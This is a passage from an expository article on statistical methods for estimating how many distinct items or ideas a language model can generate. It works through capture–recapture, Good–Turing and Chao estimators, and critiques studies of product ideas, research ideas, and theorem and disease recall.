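This cap can backfire. Suppose a streaker and one other worker have both named Bhutan. Deleting the streaker's answer turns Bhutan from a doubleton into a singleton, which raises the estimate. The other correction therefore applies the same cap only to singletons. In two UN runs with pronounced streakers, it greatly reduced the overestimates. Averaged over all five UN runs, the gain was modest, because the correction changes little when there are no streakers. It also tended to make forecasts of new items too low, because it leaves out some of the items that have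 just arrived.

Neither correction can rescue a single list. With only one worker, the quota equals that worker's own count, so the rule removes nothing.

### One model, one list

A language model under recall prompting is in the same position as that single worker. Suppose it names all 50 states once each and stops. Every class is a singleton, so the Good–Turing missing mass is 50/50 = 1. Taken literally, this means that the next answer is certain to be new, although no states remain. Chao's original formula divides by zero, and the bias-corrected form gives

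50·49 / (2·1) = 1,225

unseen states, or 1,275 in all.

For any list of n different answers, the corrected formula gives a total of n(n + 1)/2. Ten answers give 55, and the hundred composers that Gemini 3 named for Kirsten and colleagues would give 5,050. If the model lists all 50 states and names Texas a second time, there are 49 singletons and one doubleton, and the estimate drops from 1,275 to 638. The estimate therefore depends on the length of the list and on how strictly the model avoids repeats, and hardly at all on how many answers exist.

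One response is to adjust the counts for the answers that the prompt rules out. In *CrowdGather*, Rekatsinas, Deshpande and Parameswaran (2015) describe a system that can show workers an "exclude list" of items it already has and ask for others, which is very close to recall prompting. They assume that excluding some items doesn't change the relative popularity of the rest. Before estimating how many new items a request will bring, they delete the excluded items from the sample and recompute the counts.

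In the earlier oil question, excluding Saudi Arabia would remove eight of the fifteen answers. Three of the remaining seven are singletons, so the estimated chance of a new answer would rise from 3/15, or 0.20, to 3/7, or 0.43. But this adjustment works only if some earlier answers stay off the exclude list, and recall prompting puts all of them on it. The sample is then empty and the estimate is 0/0. A researcher could exclude only the most common answers as a compromise. Even then, the assumption about relative popularity is doubtful for a language model, because the answers in the prompt may influence what it writes next.

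In *Estimating the Impact of Unknown Unknowns on Aggregate Query Results*, Chung, Mortensen and colleagues (2015) instead simulated sources that list items without repeats. They varied the assumed total number of items and degree of unevenness to find the values that best reproduced the real counts. In a test where each source in turn listed all 100 items, this method worked while the Chao-type estimators failed. However, the method penalises items that appear in the simulation but not in the data, which biases its estimates towards the number already found. This helps when a list is complete, but for a single list that stopped after 30 states, the method would probably give a total near 30.

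### Comparing separate conversations

A better remedy is to hold several conversations, each without the answers from the others, and compare the lists. This is capture–recapture, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then make a second catch and count how many are marked.

Suppose that one conversation produces n1 = 40 different items, another produces n2 = 35, and m = 28 items appear in both. Then 28/35, or 80%, of the second list was already on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of everything the model could name, the first list must contain about 80% of the total, N. So n1/N is roughly m/n2, and

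N ≈ n1·n2/m = 40·35/28 = 50

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, which Berenberg and Bagrow (2018) derive the same way in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*. The two lists together contain 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different items, so about three remain unseen. Two complete lists of the states would share all 50 names and give 50·50/50 = 50, instead of 1,275.

The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a version that works better for small samples:

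(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = 41·36/29 − 1 ≈ 49.9

The added ones make the formula right on average if the second list is a random set of n2 items out of N, and n1 and n2 add up to at least N. In that case, the average of 1/(m + 1) over all possible second lists is (N + 1)/((n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)). Multiplying by (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) leaves N + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves N. The added ones also keep the answer finite when the lists have nothing in common.

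Repeats within a list no longer matter, because the information comes from repeats between lists. The estimate therefore depends heavily on matching items across lists correctly. If a judge overlooked two of the 28 shared items, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate would rise from 50 to about 54. If the judge wrongly matched two more, it would fall to about 47.

Berenberg and Bagrow met this problem when they estimated how many causes and effects people recognise. They compared short descriptions, such as "virus" and "sickness", from two public knowledge collections. Wikidata supplied 5,316 descriptions and ConceptNet 12,741, with 208 in common, so they estimated a total of about 326,000. They then merged descriptions whose vectors were nearly identical. This removed about 5% of the descriptions but lowered the estimate by about 10%, to 294,000, because merging shortens the lists and also increases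 the overlap. Both estimates assume that the two collections are independent, an assumption they question.

With more than two conversations, a version of Chao's estimator counts the conversations in which an item appears, instead of the number of times it appears. Let T be the number of conversations, Q1 the number of items that appear in exactly one of them, and Q2 the number that appear in exactly two. The estimated number of unseen items is

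((T − 1)/T) · Q1²/(2·Q2)

The formula follows from assuming that each item has the same probability π of appearing in a conversation. An item then appears in none of the T conversations with probability (1 − π)^T, in exactly one with probability T·π·(1 − π)^(T−1), and in exactly two with probability (T(T − 1)/2)·π²·(1 − π)^(T−2). Squaring the probability of exactly one and dividing by twice the probability of exactly two gives (T/(T − 1))·(1 − π)^T. Multiplying this by (T − 1)/T gives the probability of appearing in none. If items differ in π, the formula gives a lower bound, for the same reason that Chao's original formula does.

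In the example with lists of 40 and 35, 19 items appear once and 28 appear twice, so the formula gives (1/2)·361/56, or about 3.2 unseen items, compared with three from Lincoln–Petersen. The two methods agree exactly when both lists are the same length. More conversations provide more information about the rarely mentioned items.

### When every list favours the famous items

Separate conversations with one model are independent in that none influences another, but the same items are more probable in all of them, and the famous ones are likely to turn up every time. The lists then overlap more than they would if every item were equally likely, which makes the estimate too low.

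Imagine a model that can name 50 chemists. It includes each of 25 famous ones in 90% of conversations and each of 25 obscure ones in 20%. An average conversation names 27.5 chemists, and two conversations share 21.25 of them. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 27.5²/21.25, or about 36, although the model knows 50. Chapman's small-sample correction does not address this bias. In general, when every conversation has the same preferences, the estimate comes out at about

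N/(1 + v²)

where v is the coefficient of variation of the items' chances of appearing in a conversation. Here v² is about 0.40. The estimate matches N only if all the items are equally likely to appear.

More conversations can help. After five, the model would have named an average of 41.8 of the chemists. The formula based on Q1 and Q2 would add 7.9, for a total of 49.7, because by then almost all the items seen once or twice are obscure. This works so well only because the obscure chemists are all equally obscure. Much rarer names would hardly change the estimate, just like the imaginary Shakespeare's million extra words.

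The order of the answers can distort the estimate even more. If a model always lists states alphabetically and stops after 30, every conversation produces the same states, from Alabama to New Jersey, and the estimated total is 30.

Trushkowsky and colleagues saw a milder form of this among their workers, some of whom copied from lists on the web. They called it "list walking" and searched for runs of at least five answers that several workers gave in the same order. They concluded that the workers were using the same list if the shared order would be very unlikely even with extremely uneven preferences. In one UN run, copied sequences at times made up more than 40% of the answers, and after 600 answers the estimate was still 40 countries too low. Some workers copied even when naming ice cream flavours. In most runs the effect was minor because workers used different lists or started in different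 places. A researcher using a language model can check for the same problem by comparing the order of the lists as well as their contents.

### Capture–recapture on a finished dataset

Researchers had already applied capture–recapture to generated text for other purposes. In *Mark-Evaluate*, Mordido and Meinel (2020) pooled generated sentences with reference sentences, so they knew the population size in advance. They scored the generated text by how close a capture–recapture estimate came to that size.

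*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used the method where the true number was unknown, to estimate how many different statements about each everyday concept its dataset, Gen-A-tomic, contained. The researchers built the dataset by having GPT-2 XL, a small early language model, generate about 16 million general statements, such as "birds can fly", and then removing those that a classifier labelled false or badly formed.

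They took two random draws, each containing 30% of the dataset. They counted a statement in the second draw as a recapture if its BLEU score against the first draw's statements about the same concept was above 0.85. BLEU measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. Using Chapman's formula, they estimated that Gen-A-tomic has at least three times as many different statements per concept as GenericsKB, an older collection extracted from existing text.

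The result describes the dataset, not everything the model could produce, because both draws came from the same finished file. If a file holds 1,000 different statements, two random draws of 300 share about 90, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is about 300·300/90 = 1,000, the number of statements in the file. The estimate would be the same no matter how many more statements the model could produce.

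Even if the estimate is used only to count the different statements in the file, it depends on how the researchers treat rephrasings. Suppose the 1,000 statements are 500 statements, each written in two ways, and the similarity test matches every pair. About 51% of the second draw then has a match in the first, which gives 153 recaptures and an estimate of 588. Merging the pairs within each draw before comparing the draws would bring the estimate back to about 500, but Bhagavatula and colleagues don't mention doing this. A BLEU threshold of 0.85 also misses many rephrasings. Gen-A-tomic includes both "A board game can be fun" and "A board game may have fun components", which mean nearly the same thing but share too few word sequences to match. The researchers report similar results with vector-based similarity measures.

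Estimating what the model could produce would have required two separately generated batches, the second from a process that can give different results, such as random sampling in a fresh conversation. Running I2D2 twice would not have been enough, because it uses a form of beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial sentences at each step instead of choosing words by chance. The same model and prompts would normally produce the same statements again, and with complete overlap the estimate would again equal the size of the batch.

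## Product ideas and research ideas that begin to repeat

Capture–recapture needs two samples, but a single long run can also give an estimate if the model sometimes repeats itself. The sooner it repeats itself, the fewer different ideas it can probably give. Two studies counted repeats and got very different results. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) had GPT-4 write about 1,200 product ideas in one conversation, and roughly one in eight repeated an earlier idea. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had a model write 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics, and only about 200 per topic, or one in twenty, were distinct.

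Both teams used an encoder, which turns text into a vector, and counted two ideas as the same when their cosine similarity reached about 0.8. Cosine similarity is one minus cosine distance, so it is higher for texts that are more alike.

### Twelve hundred products for students

Meincke and colleagues asked a language model for ideas for physical products that could sell to American college students for less than about $50. Each idea had a name and a description of 40 to 80 words. They compared 35 prompts on sets of 100 ideas, then chose two for much longer runs. In these runs, they asked for 30 ideas at a time, kept all the earlier ideas in the model's context, and repeated the task with each request. Without this reminder, ideas in earlier tests had drifted away from the student market. They ran each prompt five times on a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo and averaged the results.

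The base prompt contained only the brief and the format. The other was a chain-of-thought prompt, which had the model work in steps, first listing short titles, then revising them to make the ideas bolder and more different, and finally writing the descriptions. It also included an instruction that no two ideas should be the same.

Repeats made up 13.8% of the ideas with the base prompt and 11.7% with chain-of-thought, or about 166 and 140 repeats in a run of 1,200 ideas. From these shares, the authors estimated that the base prompt could produce about 3,700 different ideas and the chain-of-thought prompt about 4,700. A gap of about 25 repeats therefore changed the estimate by about 1,000 ideas. The comparison also slightly favours chain-of-thought, because the authors excluded the runs (about 15% of the total) in which the model skipped the second step and wrote that its ideas were already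 bold enough.

### From repeats to the size of the pool

The method comes from Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, who wanted to know how many different ideas a group of people could produce for a new product or business. They compared the search to fishing in a lake and throwing each fish back. As more of the fish have been caught before, a new one becomes less likely. They set the probability that the next idea is new, after n ideas, at e^(−an). Adding up these probabilities over N ideas gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

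U = (1/a)·(1 − e^(−aN))

As N grows, U approaches 1/a, which is therefore the size of the whole pool, T. This is what the first section called richness. Replacing a with 1/T gives

U = T·(1 − e^(−N/T))

This is nearly the same as the earlier formula for K equally likely types, K·(1 − (1 − 1/K)^n), because (1 − 1/T)^N is very close to e^(−N/T) when T is large.

Meincke and colleagues publish their code and the equation in the form with a. One sentence in their main text wrongly describes U as increasing with every repeat, but the code subtracts the repeats from N before solving for T. With N = 1,200 and the published shares of repeats, the equation gives about 3,940 ideas for the base prompt and 4,720 for chain-of-thought. The chain-of-thought figure matches the published one, but the base-prompt figure is about 6% higher than published. The 1,200 is approximate (the paper says "around"),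 and T is proportional to N for a given share of repeats, so base-prompt runs averaging about 1,130 ideas would explain the difference.

If the equation is right, the base-prompt runs had produced about 26% of the pool, and generating another 1,200 ideas would add about 760 new ones.

Kornish and Ulrich had used the same brief for two of their five data sets. In each, 58 students wrote nearly 300 product ideas, usually five per person and without seeing one another's. The estimated pools were 2,115 and 2,056 ideas. The two studies decided differently which ideas were the same, so these estimates are not directly comparable with GPT-4's, which was almost twice as large. Kornish and Ulrich gave each rater a list of about 80 ideas and asked them to mark those that were identical or essentially identical. Two ideas counted as one if at least 70% of the raters who saw both had marked them as a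 match.

The authors also tried a threshold of 50%, but give pool estimates only for the stricter rule. The table applies the equation to both.

| Student data set | Ideas | Distinct at 70% | Pool | Distinct at 50% | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 290 | 271 | 2,115 | 252 | 1,010 |
| Second | 286 | 267 | 2,056 | 231 | 645 |

Lowering the threshold removed 19 distinct ideas from the first set and 36 from the second, and cut the estimated pool by half for the first set and by two thirds for the second. Grouping ideas more broadly reduces the total much further. When Kornish and Ulrich grouped the first set by the need each product serves, such as carrying small items while travelling, they estimated 225 needs in all. For still broader categories, such as travel, they estimated 103.

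### Popular ideas and avoided repeats

The equation is valid only if all the ideas in the pool are equally likely and each draw is independent of the earlier ones. Kornish and Ulrich state both conditions. The GPT-4 runs meet neither, and the two violations bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Unequal probabilities make the estimate too low, as in the earlier example of famous and obscure chemists. Suppose a model can produce 10,000 ideas, of which 1,000 popular ones share half the probability and the other 9,000 share the rest. In 1,200 independent draws, about 14.0% would be repeats, almost the same as with GPT-4's base prompt. The equation would then give a pool of about 3,900 ideas instead of 10,000.

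GPT-4 suggests some product ideas far more often than others. Meincke and colleagues searched a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all their prompts and found a collapsible laundry hamper 30 times, a portable smoothie maker 30 times and a bedside caddy 25 times. If 3,700 ideas were equally likely, each would appear about 0.3 times on average in a sample of that size.

Kornish and Ulrich tried to account for some ideas being more popular than others by using the group sizes in their data to estimate the probabilities. This raised their estimates for the two student sets only slightly, to 2,334 and 2,205. But most ideas in those sets appeared just once, so the data contained little information about which were rare.

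Avoiding repeats makes the estimate too high. Suppose that all T ideas are equally likely, but the model replaces a share s of its would-be repeats with new ideas. After it has found U ideas, the probability that the next one is new rises from 1 − U/T to

1 − (1 − s)·U/T

The accumulation curve then has the same shape as before, but with T/(1 − s) in place of T, at least until the pool is nearly empty. A model that avoids half its repeats would appear to have twice as many ideas as it has. If GPT-4 did this, its apparent 3,940 ideas could come from a pool of 1,970.

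The students could avoid repeats too, but only within their own five ideas. Kornish and Ulrich simulated this and found that it made almost no difference, because a repeat within five ideas was unlikely anyway. GPT-4 had more than a thousand of its own ideas in its context by the end, like the single worker who lists the US states.

A pool of 2,000 ideas or one of 10,000 could thus produce the same 13.8% of repeats, so the total number of repeats doesn't show how large the pool is. Avoidance could also explain the difference between the two prompts, because only the chain-of-thought prompt forbids repeats. If this led the model to avoid one in six of the repeats it would otherwise have made, the estimate would rise from 3,940 to about 4,720 with no change in the pool.

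Meincke and colleagues present their figures as estimates of how many product ideas a particular technique can find, not how many exist. That limit is sensible, but even the narrower claim depends on the two assumptions.

### Why the advantage of chain-of-thought faded

A second measure, which the researchers call the speed of exhaustion, uses the similarities directly. They compared each new idea with all the earlier ones, recorded the highest similarity, and plotted a smoothed curve of these values over the first 1,000 ideas. A rising curve means new ideas are becoming more similar to earlier ones.

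Ideas generated with chain-of-thought prompting were at first less similar to the ideas before them. This advantage was largest between about 100 and 500 ideas and negligible by about 750. The authors' explanation is that so few new ideas remained by then that the prompting method no longer mattered.

The paper's own pool estimates make this unlikely. By its equation, the first 750 ideas would contain about 17% of the base prompt's pool and 15% of the chain-of-thought pool. With more than four fifths of each pool still unused, a better method should still help. Either the pools are much smaller than estimated or something else removed the advantage. By that point the conversation contained hundreds of finished product descriptions, which may have influenced the next idea more than the instructions did.

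The measure also tends to rise as ideas accumulate, even if the model draws from the same distribution throughout, because each new idea has more earlier ideas that it might resemble. Comparing each new idea with 100 randomly chosen earlier ideas would remove this effect.

### Four thousand research ideas, two hundred kept

Si and colleagues generated so many ideas because they wanted a few very good ones. Their main experiment compared research proposals from a language model with proposals from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle human language. In blind reviews, the model's proposals scored higher for novelty, averaging 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84 for the researchers' proposals. The team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, write many short "seed ideas", then removed the duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals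 and ranked them.

All seven topics were about new ways to prompt language models, for purposes such as reducing social bias, writing better code or measuring uncertainty. Each request included worked examples and the titles of all the earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them. Half the time, the request also included the titles and abstracts of ten papers, chosen at random from the twenty most relevant, to make the ideas more varied.

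This was therefore a form of recall prompting. GPT-4 had seen its earlier product ideas in full, but this model saw only the titles of its earlier ideas, so it could avoid an old title and still describe much the same method under a new one.

An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the accumulation curve, averaged over the topics, eventually levelled off. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were not duplicates. The paper concludes that generating more ideas would mostly produce duplicates.

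Putting N = 4,000 and U = 200 into the pool equation gives T = 200. The term e^(−N/T) is then e^(−20), or about two billionths, so practically nothing remains to be found. The low estimate is more striking because the instruction to avoid repeats should have raised it.

At this stage, the run is many times longer than the number of distinct ideas, so the equation gives a T almost equal to U, whatever the exact length of the run. The shape of the curve is more informative. If there were exactly 200 equally likely ideas, independent draws would find about 184 of them in the first 500 and the last one after about 1,200. A curve that kept rising slowly after that would mean that some ideas are much rarer than others and the pool is larger than 200.

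### Why the two results are so far apart

The estimated pools differ by a factor of about twenty, and neither the equation nor the length of the runs can explain the difference. After 1,200 ideas, GPT-4 had produced 1,034 distinct products, while Claude cannot have produced more than about 200 distinct research ideas. But the studies differ in nearly every other respect.

| | Product ideas | Research ideas |
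|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Brief | Any student product under $50 | Prompting methods for one purpose |
| Earlier ideas in view | Full text | Titles only |
| Request to avoid repeats | Only with chain-of-thought | Always |
| Form of an idea | Name and 40–80 words | Several fixed headings, often over 200 words |
| Encoder | Universal Sentence Encoder | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 |
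| Share of distinct ideas | 86–88% of about 1,200 | 5% of 4,000 |

The narrower brief probably explains some of the twentyfold difference in pool size. Kornish and Ulrich found that people also have a smaller pool of ideas for a narrower brief, with an estimated 1,103 ideas for classroom technology and more than 2,000 for each of four broader briefs. Asking for a new prompting method that measures uncertainty is narrower still, but it would have to reduce the pool much more than the classroom brief did to explain the whole difference.

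The choice of model probably matters less. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, gave the student product brief to several models, including the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had written the research ideas. They measured diversity by the average cosine distance between ideas, and Claude scored 0.682, between the original GPT-4 at 0.585 and a later version of GPT-4 Turbo at 0.756. Average distance is a poor guide to the number of classes, as Yao's results on opinions showed, but by this measure Claude did not appear unusually repetitive when it wrote about products.

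The form of the text may explain much more. Every research idea has the same headings, such as the problem, existing methods and experiment plan, and all the ideas on a topic address nearly the same problem. Two proposals can therefore share much of their text even if their methods differ. Product descriptions have less room for shared text.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example of how strongly wording affects these scores. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

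Wording explains only part of the high similarity. When Terwiesch and colleagues compared student ideas with GPT-4's and then had all of them rephrased, 80 to 90% of the difference in diversity remained, so most of it came from the ideas themselves, at least for products.

The encoder adds a further uncertainty. Different encoders spread their scores differently, so 0.8 on one scale need not mean the same as 0.8 on another. Meincke and colleagues warn that changing the encoder could alter results dramatically. Both teams chose the cutoff by looking at examples, and some of the printed pairs show what it does:

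| Pair of ideas | Similarity | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-cranked phone charger; binder with a built-in power bank | 0.69 | Different |
| Gel seat cushion; memory foam seat cushion | 0.74 | Different |
| "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting"; "Quantum Superposition Prompting" | 0.77 | Different |
| "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition"; "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" | 0.81 | Same |
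| Two pocket sewing kits | 0.82 | Same |

The two cushions are nearly the same product, and both quantum methods have the model consider several answers at once and assign a weight to each. A person might well count each pair as one idea, and so might a judge trained on human decisions, like the one in NoveltyBench. In these examples, the cutoff makes the number of distinct ideas too high. The examples don't show how often the cutoff also merges ideas that a person would keep apart, which matters more for the low count of research ideas.

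The research examples are also hard to reconcile with the count. Si and colleagues present three ideas as a random sample, and the ideas' similarities to their nearest neighbours are 0.70, 0.77 and 0.81. If 95% of the ideas were duplicates, nearly every idea should have a neighbour above 0.8, and the chance that two or more of three random ideas lacked one would be below 1%. The examples may have come from a smaller or already filtered set.

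Both studies also compare each new idea with every earlier one, including those already counted as repeats. If B resembles A and C resembles B, C counts as a repeat even if it has little in common with A. Kornish and Ulrich noticed the problem when a chain of similar ideas put a combined backpack and umbrella in the same group as a hands-free coffee sleeve. They solved it by requiring each idea in a group to match all the others.

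Chains and accidental matches become more common as a run gets longer. Suppose that two different ideas have a one in a thousand chance of scoring above the cutoff, and that these errors are independent. The 1,200th idea would then have a 70% chance of accidentally matching at least one earlier idea, and the 4,000th a 98% chance. With a narrow topic and a fixed template, a curve could level off while the model was still producing ideas that a person would call new.

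The most direct test would be to run both encoders on both sets of ideas and have people judge a sample of pairs at each level of similarity. Until someone does this, the figure of 200 research ideas is best read as a count under one encoder and one cutoff. The narrow brief and the shared template seem the most likely reasons for the large difference, but the two studies alone cannot separate their effects.

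### Whether newer models still run out

Newer models tend to produce more varied product ideas. In the tests by Terwiesch and colleagues, nearly all the later models scored higher than the original GPT-4. The exception was o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, which scored only 0.495 because a disproportionate number of its ideas were desk organisers. No single model reached the students' score of 0.773. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, which was not significantly different from the students' score.

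Chain-of-thought, the best prompt in the 2024 study, raised GPT-4o's score only slightly, from 0.679 to 0.698. The score fell to 0.575 when the researchers had GPT-4o make each of 100 ideas bolder, twice in a row, without comparing the ideas with one another. Many of the revised products had acquired similar features, particularly scents.

The same researchers also examined whether larger sets of model ideas cover more of the ideas people come up with. For each of 200 student ideas, they found the closest match in a growing set of GPT-4o ideas. The average distance to this match fell from 0.546 with 100 model ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and the decline did not level off over that range. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711.

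This is some evidence that GPT-4o had not run out of new ideas after 1,000, since exact repeats would not have brought the set closer to the students' ideas. But small variations on old ideas could have, and the distance could not have risen anyway, because each larger set contained the smaller ones. Most of the student ideas also remained far from any match. An average distance of 0.478 is a similarity of about 0.52, well short of the 0.8 cutoff. If every tenfold increase in the number of ideas brought the same improvement, it would take more than ten million ideas for the average to reach the cutoff.

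Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products into categories instead of using similarity scores. They found that the early ideas in a GPT-4o conversation constrained the later ones, much as a person can get stuck on a first idea. Giving each conversation a different ordinary person's viewpoint made the conversations differ more from one another but increased the repetition within each. Chain-of-thought reduced that repetition, and combining the two produced more varied ideas than people did. The results also held for the newer models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. Each conversation contained only ten ideas, which is too few to show where the number of different ideas would level off in a long list.

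Recent evidence on research ideas is mostly about how narrow their range is. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares ideas taken from published papers with ideas that models generated from the same related work. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of approaches and often combined a prominent technical concept with something closely related. People more often made a specific repair, such as replacing a fragile component or separating two mechanisms that others had confused. Combining concepts this way can produce any number of new titles for proposals that remain much alike.

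Developers have responded by building systems that search for ideas instead of just asking for more. *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026) cites the redundancy that Si and colleagues found as a reason for having several cooperating programs plan and search in rounds. The paper rates the quality of the resulting ideas between that of rejected and accepted papers at a major machine-learning conference. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes other systems that compare each candidate with earlier papers or redirect the search when ideas begin to converge. It also covers DeepInnovator, a model trained to predict the next idea, which reportedly wins 80 to 94% of its comparisons with leading models. But such comparisons measure the quality of ideas, so a system could win nearly all of them with variations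 on a few dozen good ones.

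## KnowSum: how many theorems does a model know?

The pool estimates for product ideas came from long conversations in which the model could see its earlier ideas and avoid them. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, went back to separate conversations. In their method, KnowSum, researchers ask a model for a short list in each of thousands of conversations, then use the items that appear only a few times to estimate how many more the model could name. They applied it mainly to theorems and diseases, because they could check in reference works whether such an item exists and whether two names refer to the same one.

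### From lists to counts

The procedure has five steps: generate lists, verify the items, group different names for the same item, count how often each item appears, and extrapolate to a much larger sample.

The researchers planned to ask each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorem names, or 600,000 names per model, at a temperature of 1. The prompt requested variety and some rare theorems. The researchers looked up each name in Wikipedia, then in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical publications, and then in ProofWiki, a collection of proofs. They stopped at the first match and discarded names without one. Names that led to the same page, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "theorem of Pythagoras", counted as one item. Under a strict rule, the name also had to contain the word "theorem". A looser rule also accepted eleven other words, including "lemma", "law" and "conjecture".

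For diseases, they asked for 3,000 lists of 50 names and matched the names against the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue of 11,872 diseases. They also gave the models two open-ended tasks, 1,000 times each: to describe an application of language models, and to describe a language model's dream job. These answers needed no verification, and they grouped them by the distance between the answers' vectors.

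Looking items up is more reliable than comparing vectors, but it still lets errors through. Mistral 7B produced "List of theorems" 574 times and "Theorem" 279 times, and both passed because Wikipedia has pages with those titles. A match in MathSciNet is identified only by the search term, so two names for one theorem could count as two items and create false singletons.

For diseases, the researchers accepted any name at least 90% similar to a catalogue entry. On a common measure of string similarity, "hepatitis B" and "hepatitis" score exactly 90%. This may be why hepatitis was counted 4,874 times in GPT-4o's 3,000 lists under a rule that accepts only diseases of particular body parts.

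### Smoothing the forecast

The last step looks a long way ahead. The researchers set t, the size of the imagined further sample relative to the real one, to 100. For theorems, this means another 60 million names. At that distance the terms of the Good–Toulmin series are enormous, and the smoothed Good–Turing estimator shrinks them. It puts the number of new items at the sum, for s from 1 to k, of

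−(−t)^s · P(Bin(k, 1/(t + 1)) ≥ s) · f_s

Here f_s is the number of items that appeared exactly s times, and P(…) is the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with success probability 1/(t + 1).

Efron and Thisted used this formula for Shakespeare's vocabulary, and Orlitsky and colleagues later gave a simple reason why it works. Stopping the plain series after L terms tends to give a result that is too high for one value of L and too low for the next. Averaging over random values of L cancels much of this error. When L has the binomial distribution above, the term for s is included with probability P(L ≥ s), which is the extra factor in the formula. The cutoff k is the largest possible L, so items that appeared more than k times do not affect the forecast.

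Li and colleagues chose k for each model and task from 6, 8 and 10, by checking which value forecast held-out data best. With k = 8 and t = 100, the forecast is approximately

7.7·f1 − 26.4·f2 + 52.4·f3 − 65.2·f4 + 52.0·f5 − 25.9·f6 + 7.4·f7 − 0.9·f8

The large weights in the middle make the forecast sensitive to small changes. If a theorem seen three times appeared once more, it would move from f3 to f4 and lower the estimate by about 118 theorems.

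### What nine models produced

The table gives the results for theorems under the strict rule and for all diseases. Newer models have long since replaced the nine in the table.

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
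| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 213 | 686 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 298 | 306 |

The authors emphasise that the estimates change the ranking. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total. They find this plausible because GPT-4o learned from more text. They also report that GPT-3.5 had more theorems than GPT-4o at every frequency they plotted. GPT-3.5 can still get the lower estimate because half the weights in the formula are negative.

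The two totals differ by only 125 theorems, and the results table has no error bars. Other figures in the paper suggest errors larger than that. The looser rule accepts every theorem and many other items, yet DeepSeek's estimated total falls from 241 for theorems alone to 203 under that rule, and Gemini's falls from 515 to 478. For Mistral, the method estimates 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. At least one estimate in each pair must be wrong, because a part cannot be larger than the whole. Qwen's estimate of exactly zero unseen diseases looks like a negative forecast that the researchers replaced with zero.

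The samples also differ in size. The paper gives the count of each model's most frequent theorems and their shares of all valid names, so dividing a theorem's count by its share gives the total number of valid names. This was about 570,000 for DeepSeek and 536,000 for GPT-4o, but only 92,000 for Claude and 17,000 for Mistral. Claude's most common theorem appeared 5,008 times and three others 4,994 times each, so the researchers probably collected about 5,000 lists from it instead of 30,000. A fair comparison of the numbers of different theorems seen would need rarefaction to a common sample size. The forecasts have the same problem, because each is for a hundred times the model's own sample, which is 1.7 million names for Mistral and 57 million for DeepSeek.

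The seen knowledge ratio, which is the number of items seen divided by the estimated total, estimates coverage by count. Coverage by probability was far higher. GPT-4o's 536,000 valid names included only 974 different items, even under the looser rule. If all 974 had been singletons, the Good–Turing missing mass would still have been only 0.2%, which corresponds to 99.8% coverage by probability. The estimated coverage by count for the same lists is 40%.

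### Why the estimate levels off

Li and colleagues chose t = 100, where t sets how far the estimate extrapolates beyond the sample, because the estimated total rose with t but hardly changed beyond about t = 80. They write that when both t and the sample are large enough, the estimate serves as the total knowledge encoded in the model.

However, the formula levels off for any data at all. When t is large, each of the k trials has only a small chance of success, about 1/t. The probability of at least s successes is then close to C(k,s)/t^s, where C(k,s) is the number of ways to choose s trials out of k. Multiplying by t^s cancels the t, and the forecast tends to the sum of

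(−1)^(s+1) · C(k,s) · f_s

For k = 8, this is 8·f1 − 28·f2 + 56·f3 − 70·f4 + 56·f5 − 28·f6 + 8·f7 − f8. It doesn't contain t, so the estimate levels off as t grows, whether or not the model could give more new answers. For example, the weight on singletons is 7.57 at t = 80 and 7.65 at t = 100, and it never exceeds 8. Where the curve flattens depends on the counts and on the researcher's choice of k.

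As an extreme example, suppose a program prints a random 50-digit number each time it runs. After 1,000 runs, there are almost certainly 1,000 different numbers, all singletons, and the next 100,000 runs will produce about 100,000 more. With k = 8 and t = 100, the formula predicts only 7,652 new numbers. Increasing t would raise the prediction to 8,000 at most, although the program can print 10^50 different numbers.

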